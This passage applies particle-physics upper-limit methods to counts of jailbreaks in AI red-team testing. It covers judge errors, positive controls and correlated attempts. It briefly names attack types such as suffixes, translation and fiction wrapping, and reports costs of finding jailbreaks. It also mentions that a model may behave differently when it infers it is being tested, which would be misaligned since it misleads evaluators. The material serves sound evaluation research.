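Feldman and Cousins avoid empty intervals in a different way. For each possible signal, they divide the probability of each count by its probability under the allowed signal that fits it best. They then accept the counts with the highest ratios until the total probability reaches the confidence level.

Their worked example has a background of 3, a signal of 0.5 and a confidence level of 90%. With that signal, a count of zero has a probability of 3.0%. The best-fitting allowed signal for that count is zero, which gives 5.0%, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 0.61. A count of seven is slightly more probable, at 3.9%, but its best-fitting signal is 4, which gives 14.9%, so the ratio is only 0.26. The accepted counts run from zero to six, so an experimenter who sees no events keeps 0.5 as a possible signal, whereas the ordinary 90% upper limit excludes it.

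The Feldman-Cousins procedure gives an upper limit when the count is low and a two-sided interval when it is high. At 95% confidence with a background of 5, ten flags give an interval from 0.43 to 12.82 jailbreaks. Feldman and Cousins wanted this transition to be automatic because experimenters often look at the data before choosing which kind of interval to report. In their Gaussian example, that habit reduces the coverage of supposedly 90% intervals to 85% for some true values. A red team that reports an upper limit after a good run and a range after a bad one has the same problem. In *Presentation of Search Results*, Read recommends Feldman-Cousins intervals for measuring established signals and CLs for excluding signals that have not appeared.

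The Feldman-Cousins method separates the interval from the test of fit. To judge the fit of a low count, Feldman and Cousins suggest using the probability of a count that low or lower under the best-fitting signal. When the count is below the expected background, the best-fitting signal is zero and this probability is CLb. Their tables print an interval in italics as a warning if this probability is below 1%.

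Feldman and Cousins's upper limits still shrink at low counts, and by more than CLs limits do. For a count of zero, the 95% limit is 3.09 with no expected background, 1.54 with an expected background of 5 and 1.49 with an expected background of 10. If two teams' judges both flag nothing, the team whose judge is expected to raise more false flags can report an upper limit on the jailbreak rate about half as high. Feldman and Cousins acknowledge that this bothers people, but reply that the objection treats the limit as a probability for the signal, when it is based on the probability of the data. In Porter's view, the short intervals suggest a precision the measurement does not have.

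### The expected limit

Feldman and Cousins recommend that whenever the count is below the expected background, experimenters also report their sensitivity, which is the average upper limit from many experiments with the same expected background and no signal. For a background of 5, the sensitivity is 6.32 jailbreaks at 95% confidence. Seeing this beside a limit of 1.88 from a single flag, a reader can tell that the limit is low largely because the count was unusually low.

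Physicists also use the expected limit, which is the median limit under background alone. Cowan and Lista describe it as a check on anomalously low limits and note that the median, unlike the mean, is still the median after a change of scale. With a background of 5, the median run has five flags, and the expected CLs limit is 6.33 jailbreaks, a rate of 1.27%. The run with one flag gave a limit of 0.69%, just over half the expected limit.

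Testers can calculate an expected limit before they make any attempts, which also helps them decide how many they need. But the calculation uses the same assumed background as the observed limit. If the updated judge averages 2 false flags, the expected limit should be 0.96%. A gap between the two limits therefore shows that the count was low for the assumed background, but not whether chance or a wrong background caused it.

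### Power-constrained limits

Cowan, Cranmer and colleagues (2011), in *Power-Constrained Limits*, make sensitivity part of the limit. They exclude a signal only if its p-value is below 5% and the test had at least a 16% chance, called its power, of excluding that signal if no signal was present.

With a background of 5, a p-value test excludes a signal of 2.7 jailbreaks only if there are two flags or fewer. Background alone gives such a low count 12% of the time. This is the test's power, and it is too low, so the signal stays in the interval. Three flags are enough to exclude a signal of 2.8, which raises the power to 27%. The power first becomes high enough at a signal of 2.75, so the power-constrained limit never falls below that value. Coverage is 100% for signals below 2.75 and the same as the ordinary p-value limit's for signals above it. Cowan and colleagues regard this as more transparent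 than CLs, whose coverage varies with the size of the signal.

The minimum power is a convention, but the choice greatly affects the limit. In 2011 Cowan and colleagues called a minimum of 50% too extreme, because it would raise the limit in half of all experiments without a signal. By 2025 Cowan was recommending 50% for ATLAS, an experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. One reason is that experimenters sometimes overstate their uncertainties to be cautious. This widens the range of possible limits, which can lower a floor based on 16% power and so make the reported limit stronger. A floor based on 50% power is the median limit, which moves less, and upward. With this floor, the experimenter reports the higher of the observed and expected limits. Cowan also advises publishing the unconstrained limit, so that readers can see whether the floor changed the result.

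The table compares the methods for a background of 5, with each limit given as a number of jailbreaks.

| Flags seen | CLs | Feldman-Cousins | Power-constrained, 16% | Power-constrained, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1.54 | 2.75 | 5.51 |
| 1 | 3.45 | 1.88 | 2.75 | 5.51 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 2.49 | 2.75 | 5.51 |
| 3 | 4.66 | 3.58 | 2.75 | 5.51 |
| 5 | 6.33 | 6.26 | 5.51 | 5.51 |

The CDF and D0 experiments at the Tevatron collider considered power-constrained limits for their Higgs search. *Combined CDF and D0 Upper Limits on Standard Model Higgs Boson Production* (2011) reports that using them would have widened the range of masses the experiments expected to exclude by about 40%. The experiments kept CLs, partly because power-constrained limits wrongly exclude real signals more often and depend on an arbitrary threshold. Cousins adds that with the 16% minimum, the limit still mixes goodness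 of fit with interval estimation.

### The dispute over a ratio of p-values

Critics of CLs object that dividing one p-value by another has no clear basis in statistical theory. Cousins writes that the method's inventors relied on reasoning "apparently not in the statistics literature" and benefited from some numerical coincidences. The statistician Allan Birnbaum had already proposed a similar ratio in 1962 as a measure of evidence, but he later considered it only a heuristic.

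The extra coverage is also contentious. Cowan and colleagues point out that physicists can calculate the true coverage of a CLs limit but seldom publish it, so a reader who sees "95%" does not know how far the true coverage exceeds that figure. Feldman and Cousins consider unstated extra coverage a defect in any method. They think an experimenter who wants to be right more than 95% of the time should choose a higher confidence level and state it.

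Defenders can reply that CLs has a Bayesian justification in simple cases. Suppose that before the run an analyst considers every signal from zero upwards equally plausible. After *n* flags, the probability of each signal is proportional to (*s* + *b*)^*n* · e^(−(*s* + *b*)). The probability that the signal exceeds some value *S* is the area under this curve above *S*, divided by the whole area above zero. Each area is proportional to a Poisson probability of *n* events or fewer, which gives

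P(signal > *S*) = P(at most *n* flags, if the mean is *S* + *b*) / P(at most *n* flags, if the mean is *b*)

The right-hand side is CLs. After one flag with a background of 5, an analyst with this uniform prior is therefore 95% sure that the signal is below 3.45. CLs and a uniform prior also give the same limits for Gaussian readings. The CDF and D0 experiments valued the close agreement between their CLs and Bayesian limits as a cross-check on complicated calculations. For a single count with a known background, the agreement is not a check because the two formulas are identical.

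The strength of this defence depends on how well justified the uniform prior is. Cowan and Lista note that the prior doesn't follow from any fundamental rule and cannot represent a reasonable degree of belief. It spreads probability over an infinite range, so the signal has zero probability of lying between any two finite values. They treat it as a convenient way to produce limits whose coverage physicists can then study. A tester who already has good reason to expect a very low jailbreak rate would choose a different prior and get a lower limit.

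Cowan and Lista also suggest using reasonable priors to check a frequentist interval. If the interval contains much less than 95% of the posterior probability, it is a poor guide to the true value. The p-value limit of 1.30 jailbreaks, from two flags with a background of 5, fails this test. At that limit the p-value is 5% and CLb is 12.5%, so CLs is 40%. An analyst with a uniform prior would see only a 60% chance that the true value is below this "95%" limit.

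## Judge errors and test sensitivity in red-team counts

The limits above assume that the judge flags every real jailbreak. Judges miss some, so testers have to raise a limit on flagged jailbreaks to get a limit on all jailbreaks. Particle physicists make the same correction because no detector records every event they are looking for, and nearly all of their terms have direct equivalents in red-teaming.

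### Physics terms and their red-team counterparts

| Particle search | Red-team test | Symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Signal event | Harmful answer | |
| Strength of the signal | Jailbreak rate | *p* |
| Background event | False flag on a harmless answer | *φ*, the chance per harmless answer |
| Efficiency, the share of signal events that the experiment records and keeps | Judge sensitivity | *η* |
| Exposure, the amount of data collected | Number of attempts | *n* |

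The expected number of flags is then

*npη* + *n*(1 − *p*)*φ*

The first term is *s*, the expected number of flags from real jailbreaks, and the second is the background *b*. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the same sum for a single answer. Dividing a limit on *s* by *nη* gives a limit on the jailbreak rate.

Red-team counts don't quite match collider counts. In a collider, signal and background come from separate processes and add up. In a red-team test, an attempt that produces a harmful answer can't also produce a false flag, so each jailbreak slightly lowers the expected background. At a jailbreak rate of 1%, an expected background of 5 falls to 4.95, which makes no practical difference.

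Searches of preprints in late 2026 turned up no study that applies CLs to a red-team count, though company reports could contain one. The closest work found, *VERaiPHY* (2026), is about validating AI methods that analyse physics data. It defines CLs and equates a classifier's two kinds of error with background misidentification and lost signal efficiency.

The limits that AI evaluators do publish are simpler. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports that a check of an evaluation protocol produced no false alarms on 20 components. The ordinary binomial upper limit on the false-alarm rate is then 13.9%, below the 20% tolerance set in advance. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, use the rule of three to estimate the cost of finding a jailbreak. They tried combinations of known techniques on several chatbots, looking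 for universal jailbreaks, which succeed on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Taking 3 as the largest expected number consistent with finding none, they calculate with 95% confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find one. For Grok 4.5 and chemical weapons, they estimate a cost of $102. The formula does not account for jailbreaks that the judge misses.

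### One flag where the testers expected five

Suppose testers make 500 attempts with a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and has a sensitivity of 0.9. They expect 5 false flags but get only one flag in total. The p-value limit for this count rejects every jailbreak rate, including zero, while CLs allows up to 3.45 flagged jailbreaks. The judge would flag about 450 of 500 harmful answers, so the CLs upper limit on the jailbreak rate is 3.45/450, or 0.77%. With a sensitivity of 1 and the same false-flag rate, the limit would be 0.69%.

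The sensitivity of 0.9 comes from outside the run. If it has fallen to 0.3, the judge would flag only 150 of 500 harmful answers, and the limit should be 3.45/150, or 2.3%. CLs does not protect against this error, because both of its probabilities concern the number of flags, and sensitivity is used only in the division afterwards.

### Faults that reduce both kinds of flag

A fault that lowers a judge's sensitivity may well lower its false-flag rate too, because a judge that requires more evidence before flagging an answer will flag fewer harmless answers and miss more harmful ones. *MultiBreak* (2026), a test set of multi-turn jailbreaks, shows this trade-off between two judges. Llama Guard caught more of the harmful answers but also flagged many harmless ones. The judge based on GPT-4.1-mini had a much lower false-flag rate but agreed less often with human labels.

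Test software can have the same effect. A judge sometimes cannot score an answer, for example because the call failed or the provider's filter blocked the text. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, found that PyRIT, an open-source red-teaming tool, recorded such cases as failed attacks. If a fraction *u*₁ of harmful answers and *u*₀ of harmless ones go unscored, the sensitivity falls from *η* to *η*(1 − *u*₁) and the false-flag rate from *φ* to *φ*(1 − *u*₀). Noumi and colleagues expect *u*₁ to be larger than *u*₀, because answers that trip a filter or comply only in part often come from attacks that were working.

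If two-thirds of both kinds go unscored in the 500-attempt run, the sensitivity falls from 0.9 to 0.3 and the expected number of false flags falls from 5 to 1.67. For a system that never yields to a jailbreak, the probability of exactly one flag is then 31%, compared with 3.4% if the judge works as the testers believe. The single flag is therefore about 9 times as likely with the fault as without it. Testers who gave such a fault a 5% chance before the run should now give it about 33%. With the fault, the correct CLs limit is 3.90/150, or 2.6%, more than three times the 0.77% they would report.

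So although an oddly low count lowers the CLs limit, it is a reason to distrust that limit.

The count may also look normal when the judge is faulty. If the true jailbreak rate is 2%, the faulty judge flags 3 real jailbreaks and makes 1.6 false flags on average. The total of 4.6 is close to the 5 that the testers expect from false flags alone, so CLb will usually be unremarkable. But about 90% of runs would give a "95%" limit below the true rate.

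Pagano (2026), in *Silent coverage failures in rare-event searches*, studies the same problem in searches for dark matter and rare nuclear decays. If an experiment loses a uniform fraction of its signal, its data look exactly like those from a weaker signal with no loss, so the upper limit can be too low even when the fit is perfect. Under Pagano's approximate formula, a loss that shifts the estimated signal down by one standard error reduces the coverage of a 95% upper limit to about 74%.

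*The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) explains that wrongly excluding a particle does little damage, because the same experiment or another one can find it later. If a red team wrongly excludes a jailbreak rate, an attacker may be the one who discovers the error. That is a reason not to copy the 95% level from physics without thinking about it.

### Checking every flag by hand

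Testers can remove the background by reading every flagged answer and discarding the false flags. In the example, they have only one answer to read. If it is harmless, the count of confirmed jailbreaks is zero and the limit is 3.00/450, or 0.67%. If it is harmful, the limit is 4.74/450, or 1.05%. Once people have reliably checked every flag, no background remains and the p-value and CLs limits agree, so CLs adds nothing.

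The human check doesn't find the missed jailbreaks, since nobody has read the answers that the judge passed. With a sensitivity of 0.3, the upper limit after finding no confirmed jailbreaks should be 2.0%, but the testers would still report 0.67%. The number of false flags was also the only sign that the judge had changed, and discarding them removed it. It therefore makes sense to publish the number of flags before and after the human check.

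If testers read 100 random unflagged answers and find nothing harmful, they have shown only that at most 3% of the unflagged answers are harmful. That limit is weaker than the one they were trying to check, and they have learned almost nothing about sensitivity. The software described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) uses human labels to correct a model judge's verdicts, and reports no statistics when it has fewer than 15 labels. That minimum is far too low for rare jailbreaks. If 1% of answers are harmful, 15 random answers will include no harmful ones 86% of the time, in which case the labels cannot reveal what the judge misses.

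### Measured error rates

To measure a judge's sensitivity, researchers need a set of answers that includes many harmful ones. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six published judges with human labels on two such sets. JailbreakQR has 400 answers from four older models, and three people labelled each answer by majority vote. JailMeter-Eva leaves out plain refusals and has 330 answers from GPT-4o mini, of which 73 are successful jailbreaks. The best judge on both sets was JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer on each.

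Timm and colleagues checked their judge, which combines three automated scores, against human labels for 600 jailbreak attempts. The table compares the results. The sensitivities for Mu's judges are calculated from the accuracy figures in the paper.

| Judge and labelled set | False-flag rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| JADES on JailbreakQR (Mu) | 5.8% | 91% |
| JADES on JailMeter-Eva (Mu) | 3.9% | 92% |
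| JailbreakBench judge on JailMeter-Eva (Mu) | 12% | 75% |
| Three-score judge on 600 attempts (Timm and colleagues) | 2.3% | 76% |

At a false-flag rate of 5.8%, testers should expect 29 false flags in 500 attempts. The CLs limit from a typical run without jailbreaks would be about 2.7%, compared with 1.4% for the judge in the example. False flags may be rarer on a system that refuses nearly everything, since a good judge can recognise a plain refusal. Crude judges raise more false flags even on such a system. Noumi and colleagues found that most of the jailbreaks one tool reported were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase.

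The 76% sensitivity measured by Timm and colleagues depends on the mix of answers they sampled. For Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two systems that were often jailbroken, they drew a sample balanced between answers the judge had flagged and answers it had not. In the final human labels, 188 of the 194 flagged answers and 58 of the 206 unflagged ones were jailbreaks. The mix may be different in ordinary use. If the judge flagged 20% of all answers, and the same proportions of flagged and unflagged answers were jailbreaks, its sensitivity would be only 46%.

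The first comparison with human labels put missed jailbreaks at 28.5%. Reviewers then relabelled the 84 answers on which the human labeller and the judge had disagreed, without seeing either verdict, and the figure fell to 23.6%. Because they did not recheck the answers on which both had agreed, relabelling could only lower the measured error rates.

In biology, the judge missed 33% of the jailbreaks. A jailbreak counts as universal only if the judge flags at least 54 of 72 answers. If misses were random, a technique that worked on every request would get about 48 flags on average and pass less than 10% of the time. The random search found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four main systems. Misses are probably not random, and ten expert-built techniques did pass in biology on the older Grok 4.3, so a strong jailbreak can still pass the test. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that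 their tests may have produced more jailbreaks than they counted, and argue that this doesn't affect the ranking of the systems. However, undercounting can make an upper limit on one system's rate too low.

Some judges count any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. Nguyen and colleagues tested this rule by sending 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small open model, 100 times each without any jailbreak. The attack succeeded on 100% of the requests under the refusal-phrase rule. The rate was 50% when Qwen3-30B judged the answers using a written scoring guide, and about 42% in an informal reading by hand.

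Repetition explains much of such a gap. When testers sample 100 answers per request and count the request as a success if any answer passes, the judge has 100 chances to make a mistake. If it has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless answer, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of the 100 answers 63% of the time. At 5% this rises to 99%. A false-flag rate measured on single answers can therefore greatly understate the background of false successes when testers count requests.

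The errors also depend on the attack. When Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, the refusal-phrase rule counted 96% as successes and the model judge 2.7%. In 31 of 50 answers they read, the model had only translated the request back into English. For DeepInception, an attack that wraps the request in layers of fiction, the model judge counted 37% as successes and a third judge counted none. Either judge could be wrong, but if many of those successes were real, the third judge's sensitivity varies by attack.

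### Positive controls

Physicists want to know how likely a search was to find a signal if one existed, and power-constrained limits account for this probability. Red teams can get similar information from a positive control, a model known to have the weakness or capability in question. They run the whole procedure on it and record how often they succeed. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the success rate, and argues that without it nobody can weigh a test that elicits no harm (a null result).

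A control model tests the rest of the setup as well as the judge. If a faulty script returns blank answers to 400 of 500 prompts, successes on the control model will fall by about 80%, which testers will easily notice if they know how many to expect. For a dangerous-capability test, the control also shows whether the prompts and tools are good enough to bring out the capability.

Testers can test the judge separately by mixing answers they know to be harmful into the run. Twenty are enough to detect the fault in the example. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 would flag about 18 of them, and one with a sensitivity of 0.3 about 6. If the testers distrust any judge that flags 12 or fewer, they will be wrong about either judge less than 0.2% of the time. The count of false flags gave much weaker evidence of the fault, and none when real jailbreaks offset the shortfall in false flags.

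The planted answers must resemble the harmful answers the tested system would give, which are hard to obtain when the system rarely gives any. Timm and colleagues included 100 answers each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in their human check. None was a jailbreak, so the sensitivity estimate comes entirely from the two weaker systems. Kaur raises a further problem with control models. A system may behave differently when it infers that it is being tested, in which case the success rate on the control overstates what the procedure would find in the real target.

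### Separating unsafe models from acceptable ones

A high success rate on the control is not enough by itself. A procedure might also elicit some harmful output from nearly every acceptable model, and then a failure to do so says little about which kind of model the testers have. Kaur's measure therefore uses two rates. Let *q*₁ be the probability that the procedure elicits harm from an unsafe model, and *q*₀ the probability that it does so from an acceptable one. The evidence from one null result, in bits, is

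|log₂[(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)]|

One bit halves the odds that the model is unsafe. Kaur illustrates the formula with an adaptive campaign, counted as a single trial, that elicits harm from an unsafe model with probability 0.9 and from an acceptable one with probability 0.1. A null result is then 9 times as likely if the model is acceptable (90% versus 10%), which amounts to 3.17 bits and lowers the probability that the model is unsafe from 50% to 10%. A fixed list of prompts that elicits harm once in 1,000 tries from an unsafe model, and half as often from an acceptable one, needs about 4,400 prompts to supply as much evidence.

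If a campaign's success rate is 0.9 on both unsafe and safe models, a null result gives no evidence that a model is safe. If the rates are 0.9 on unsafe models and 0.85 on safe ones, five null campaigns together give 2.92 bits of evidence, less than one null campaign gives when the rates are 0.9 and 0.1. An attack success rate measured only on unsafe models would be 90% in all three cases.

Missed successes reduce the evidence from a null campaign, while false flags leave it unchanged if they are equally common for both kinds of model. If a judge recognises only a third of successful campaigns, the rates of 0.9 and 0.1 fall to 0.3 and 0.033, and the evidence from one null campaign drops from 3.17 bits to 0.47. If the judge instead recognises every success but also raises a false flag in half of all campaigns, whichever kind of model is tested, null results become half as common for both kinds.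 The ratio is therefore still 9, and a null campaign still gives 3.17 bits. The background cancels here for the same reason that it cancels in CLs when there are no flags.

Kaur's bits depend on how the testers define "unsafe" and "acceptable", whereas an upper limit needs neither definition. The rate for acceptable models is harder to measure than the rate for unsafe ones, because the testers would need models they already know to be acceptable. If they can only put an upper bound on that rate, Kaur suggests using the bound, which understates the evidence from a null result.

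## When red-team attempts are not independent

The limits so far come from multiplying failure probabilities, which is valid only if attempts are independent. Red-team attempts rarely are, because testers reword one request many times, repeat a prompt with different random seeds, and study each refusal before writing the next prompt. Part of the limit from a run with no successes still holds without independence, though it may not be the part the testers wanted.

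### What a clean run still limits

Let *h*₁ be the probability that the first attempt succeeds, *h*₂ the probability that the second succeeds if the first has failed, and so on, each time given that every earlier attempt failed. Whether or not the attempts are independent,

P(*n* failures) = (1 − *h*₁) · (1 − *h*₂) · … · (1 − *h*ₙ)

If every *h* is at least *q*, this product is at most (1 − *q*)^*n*. After 500 failures, testers can therefore reject, at the 5% level, any hypothesis under which the chance of success was above 0.6% at every step. They can also reject any hypothesis under which the average *h* was above 0.60%. Since 1 − *h* is never more than e^(−*h*), the product is at most e raised to minus the sum of the *h* values. If the average is above 0.60%, that sum is above 3.00, and the probability of 500 straight failures is below 5%.

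Dependence alone does not invalidate the 0.6% upper limit. If attackers get better with each failure, a run with no successes is less likely than if their chance of success had stayed at its starting rate, so 0.6% is a cautious limit on that starting rate.

Problems arise when past failures lower the chance of the next success. Suppose all 500 prompts are rewordings of one request and the system treats them all alike. After the first refusal, the other 499 attempts cannot succeed. The probability of 500 refusals is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the chance that a request of this kind works, so the 95% upper limit on *p* is 95%. The average *h* is still below 0.60%, but only because 499 of the 500 values are zero.

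The limit can also mislead when the rate that matters differs from the rate throughout the run, for example because the testers were still improving when the run ended.

### Twenty families of prompts

Most test sets fall between 500 unrelated prompts and 500 copies of one prompt. For example, a test set might have 20 families of prompts, each built from one template, with 25 attempts per family and no successes. The testers want an upper limit on the mean success rate across all the families they might have drawn.

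In the usual model, each family has its own success rate, and attempts within a family are independent at that rate. The family rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β, so the number of successes in a family has a beta-binomial distribution. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) describes the same model for AI benchmarks, with each question in place of a family.

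The mean rate is μ = α/(α + β). The intra-cluster correlation, which measures how similar outcomes are within a family, is ρ = 1/(1 + α + β). Every family has the same rate when ρ = 0, and the attempts in each family either all succeed or all fail when ρ = 1.

Each failure in a family is evidence that its rate is low, and mathematically it adds 1 to β. After *j* failures, the next attempt fails with probability (β + *j*)/(α + β + *j*). Multiplying these gives the probability that all *m* attempts in a family fail:

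P(no success in *m* attempts) = β/(α + β) · (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) · … · (β + *m* − 1)/(α + β + *m* − 1)

For all 20 families to be clean with probability 5%, each one must be clean with probability 0.05^(1/20), or 86.1%. At a correlation of 0.1, α + β is 9, and a family of 25 attempts is clean with probability 86.1% when α is 0.109. The upper limit on the mean rate is therefore 0.109/9, about 1.2%, which is twice the limit for independent attempts. The limit rises to 3.9% at a correlation of 0.5. At a correlation of 1, it is 13.9%, because the testers have in effect made only 20 attempts.

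At the 1.2% limit, the first attempt in a family has a 1.2% chance of success, but after 24 failures the twenty-fifth has only a 0.33% chance. These chances still average 0.60% over all 25 attempts, as the general argument requires. The testers wanted a limit on the chance of success for the first attempt in a new family, which is 1.2% here.

Adding families lowers the limit much more than adding attempts per family. With 100 families and 5 attempts each, the limit is 0.72% at a correlation of 0.1 and 1.3% at 0.5. With 500 families and one attempt each, it is 0.60% at any correlation, if the testers drew the families at random.

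### The design-effect shortcut

A common shortcut replaces the number of attempts with a smaller effective number. Any two attempts in the same family have a covariance of ρμ(1 − μ). Adding up the covariances for all pairs shows that the count varies more than it would with independent attempts, by a factor called the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

With 25 attempts per family and a within-family correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 500 attempts are equivalent to about 147 independent ones. With no successes in 147 independent attempts, the upper limit is 2.0%, compared with 1.2% from the beta-binomial model.

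The two answers differ because the shortcut matches the variance of the count, while the limit after a clean run depends only on the probability of zero successes. A few families with many successes each raise the variance a lot but affect the chance of a clean run much less, because further successes in a family make no difference after the first. At a mean rate of 1.2%, under the beta-binomial model, 500 attempts have the same chance of a clean run as 246 independent ones.

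Kaur calls the design effect a first-order heuristic and recommends the beta-binomial model or another method that models the dependence directly. But the beta distribution is also an assumption. For a given mean and correlation, clean runs are most likely if some families are immune and all the others share one rate. The table compares the limits for the example, including the limit in that worst case.

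| Correlation within families | Beta-binomial | Worst case | Design-effect shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60% | 0.60% | 0.60% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 3.9% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 1 | 13.9% | 13.9% | 13.9% |

So in this example, the crude shortcut gives a result close to the worst case or above it. A tester who knows the correlation but has no good evidence for the beta shape might reasonably prefer the shortcut.

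The testers have to get the correlation from outside the run, because a clean run is compatible with any value. Their choice greatly affects the upper limit. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) gives a Bayesian version of the beta-binomial model for benchmarks whose questions come in groups. Its default prior is uniform over the mean rate and puts half its weight on correlations above 0.59. With that prior, 20 clean families of 25 attempts each give a 95% probability that the mean rate is below about 8%.

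Resampling the data does not help either. Dinu and Zeba (2026), in *Cortex*, describe a bootstrap for attack success rates that repeatedly draws whole test cases from the results and recalculates the rate each time. Drawing whole cases preserves the correlation within them. But if every case has the same result, every resample does too, and the interval shrinks to a single point, which is zero when no attack succeeded. Dinu and Zeba warn that such an interval is not evidence of zero uncertainty.

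### Correlations in published data

The best measurements come from Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They tested all twelve combinations of three attacks, two models and two judges. For each combination, they made 10,000 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests and fitted a beta distribution to the requests' success rates. The fitted parameters imply correlations between attempts at the same request of about 0.06 to 0.6, with a median of 0.23.

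| Attack | Target | Correlation (two judges) |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes to letters and capitals | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.06 and 0.06 |
| Random changes to letters and capitals | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.28 and 0.29 |
| Rewriting by a trained attack model | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.11 and 0.14 |
| Rewriting by a trained attack model | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.17 and 0.17 |
| Generated suffixes | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.32 and 0.36 |
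| Generated suffixes | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.61 and 0.63 |

The correlation depends much more on the attack and the target than on the judge, so a tester can't just assume a textbook value of 0.1. All of these combinations had mean success rates above 3%, so the figures may not apply to a system on which attacks almost never succeed.

Correlation also helps explain why rankings of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the suffix attack succeeded more often on a single attempt than the random changes, but it kept succeeding on the same requests. By 15 attempts per request, the random changes had succeeded on more requests. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, changing the number and arrangement of attempts also reversed the ranking of two attacks.

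The beta shape fit moderately well, with nine of the twelve fits passing Feng and colleagues' checks. They attribute the three weaker fits to borderline p-values or to too many requests with rates near 0 or 1, a pattern closer to the worst case in the table above. Even so, from 100 attempts per request, the beta model predicted the share of requests that would succeed at least once within 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method was off by 12 points. It took each request's observed rate as its true rate, so it treated every request with no successes in 100 attempts as immune.

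*Escaping Alignment* (2026) instead proposes a model, borrowed from the physics of escape from a trap, in which success rates across prompts follow a log-normal distribution. A log-normal and a beta distribution with the same mean and correlation can give different upper limits, and we cannot tell from a run with no successes which distribution is right.

Dangerous-capability tests show the same dependence. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI systems can rediscover real software flaws, with four passes per system on each flaw. Even after accounting for each system's ability and each flaw's difficulty, repeated passes were more alike than the binomial model predicts. The beta-binomial model's estimated log predictive score on held-out data was 155 points higher than the binomial model's, with a standard error of 21.

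Changing the random seed, which fixes the chance element in a model's answers, also adds little variety. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 plain harmful requests to four small open models, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Even at the highest temperature, 76% to 87% of prompts, depending on the model, got the same label on all five seeds.

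For an upper limit, the prompts whose labels stayed the same matter more than those whose labels changed, which Larsen emphasises because they show that a single answer can misrepresent a system. Llama 3.1 8B refused 79% of the time across all temperatures. If its answers were independent at that rate, about 69% of prompts would get mixed labels from five seeds. At the highest temperature, 24% did. A beta-binomial model matches that figure with a within-prompt correlation of roughly 0.65. At that correlation, five seeds per prompt give about as much information as 1.4 independent prompts.

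Attempts by the same person are surely correlated, but this correlation is harder to quantify. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on an open competition in which people hid malicious instructions in material that AI agents would read. A small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the organisers invited 405 people to test a jailbreak defence, from newcomers to full-time bug-bounty hunters. A thousand failed attempts by one newcomer are poor evidence about what a bounty hunter would achieve.

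### Answers, seeds and models counted as trials

Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2 is an early example of the problem. The company sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts, and the judge flagged four prompts. If one harmful answer was enough to flag a prompt, the number of harmful answers was between 4 and 20 out of 1,640.

Suppose 20 of the 1,640 answers were harmful. The harmful share is then 1.2% whether one counts answers or prompts, but the upper limits differ. Treating the 1,640 answers as independent gives a limit of 1.8%, and treating the 328 prompts as independent gives 2.8%. In this case the higher limit is right, because all five answers to each prompt had the same result, so the extra four added no information. Kaur notes that for one flagged prompt, the report describes the attack as disrupting about half of the sampled answers. The report describes this correlation only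 in words and gives no number for it.

More recently, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), researchers at the chip company Qualcomm, studied how much published jailbreak rates depend on chance. Their appendix describes confidence intervals that pool 1,000 prompts and five seeds as 5,000 trials. For a success rate of 50%, the formula gives an interval of ±1.4 percentage points. If results for the same prompt had the correlation of 0.65 estimated from Larsen's data, the 5,000 trials would be equivalent to about 1,400 independent ones, and the interval would be ±2.6 points. Their seeds restart the whole attack, so the true correlation may well be lower.

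The number of prompts matters even more. When discussing seeds, Monteuuis and colleagues refer to a 10-prompt evaluation set, where one changed verdict moves the rate by 10 points. With 10 prompts and five seeds, the same formula gives about ±13 points, even if all 50 runs are independent.

Trials pooled across models may also not be independent. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026), a study of attacks on healthcare agents, replayed the same 20 scenarios on five models and counted 100 trials for each type of attack. It acknowledges that these trials are not fully independent, and adds a test that treats each scenario as one unit when comparing two designs. Independence would matter most if no attack succeeded. With 100 independent trials, the upper limit on the success rate would then be 3.0%. If all five models always gave the same result on a given scenario, the limit would be 13.9%, the same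 as for 20 trials.

### A campaign as one trial

In an adaptive campaign, attackers choose each prompt based on earlier answers. The attempts are not a sample from a fixed population of prompts, so a per-prompt limit has no obvious meaning outside that campaign. Kaur therefore counts a hundred prompts from one expert, each based on the last, as one trial. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the statistics in their own favour by counting the prompts separately. Dinu and Zeba follow the same rule and add that each campaign needs a fixed budget, because results from different budgets are not comparable.

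Ten independent campaigns without a success give an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26%, on the probability that a campaign succeeds. Lowering the limit to 10% takes 29 such campaigns, and lowering it to 5% takes 59.

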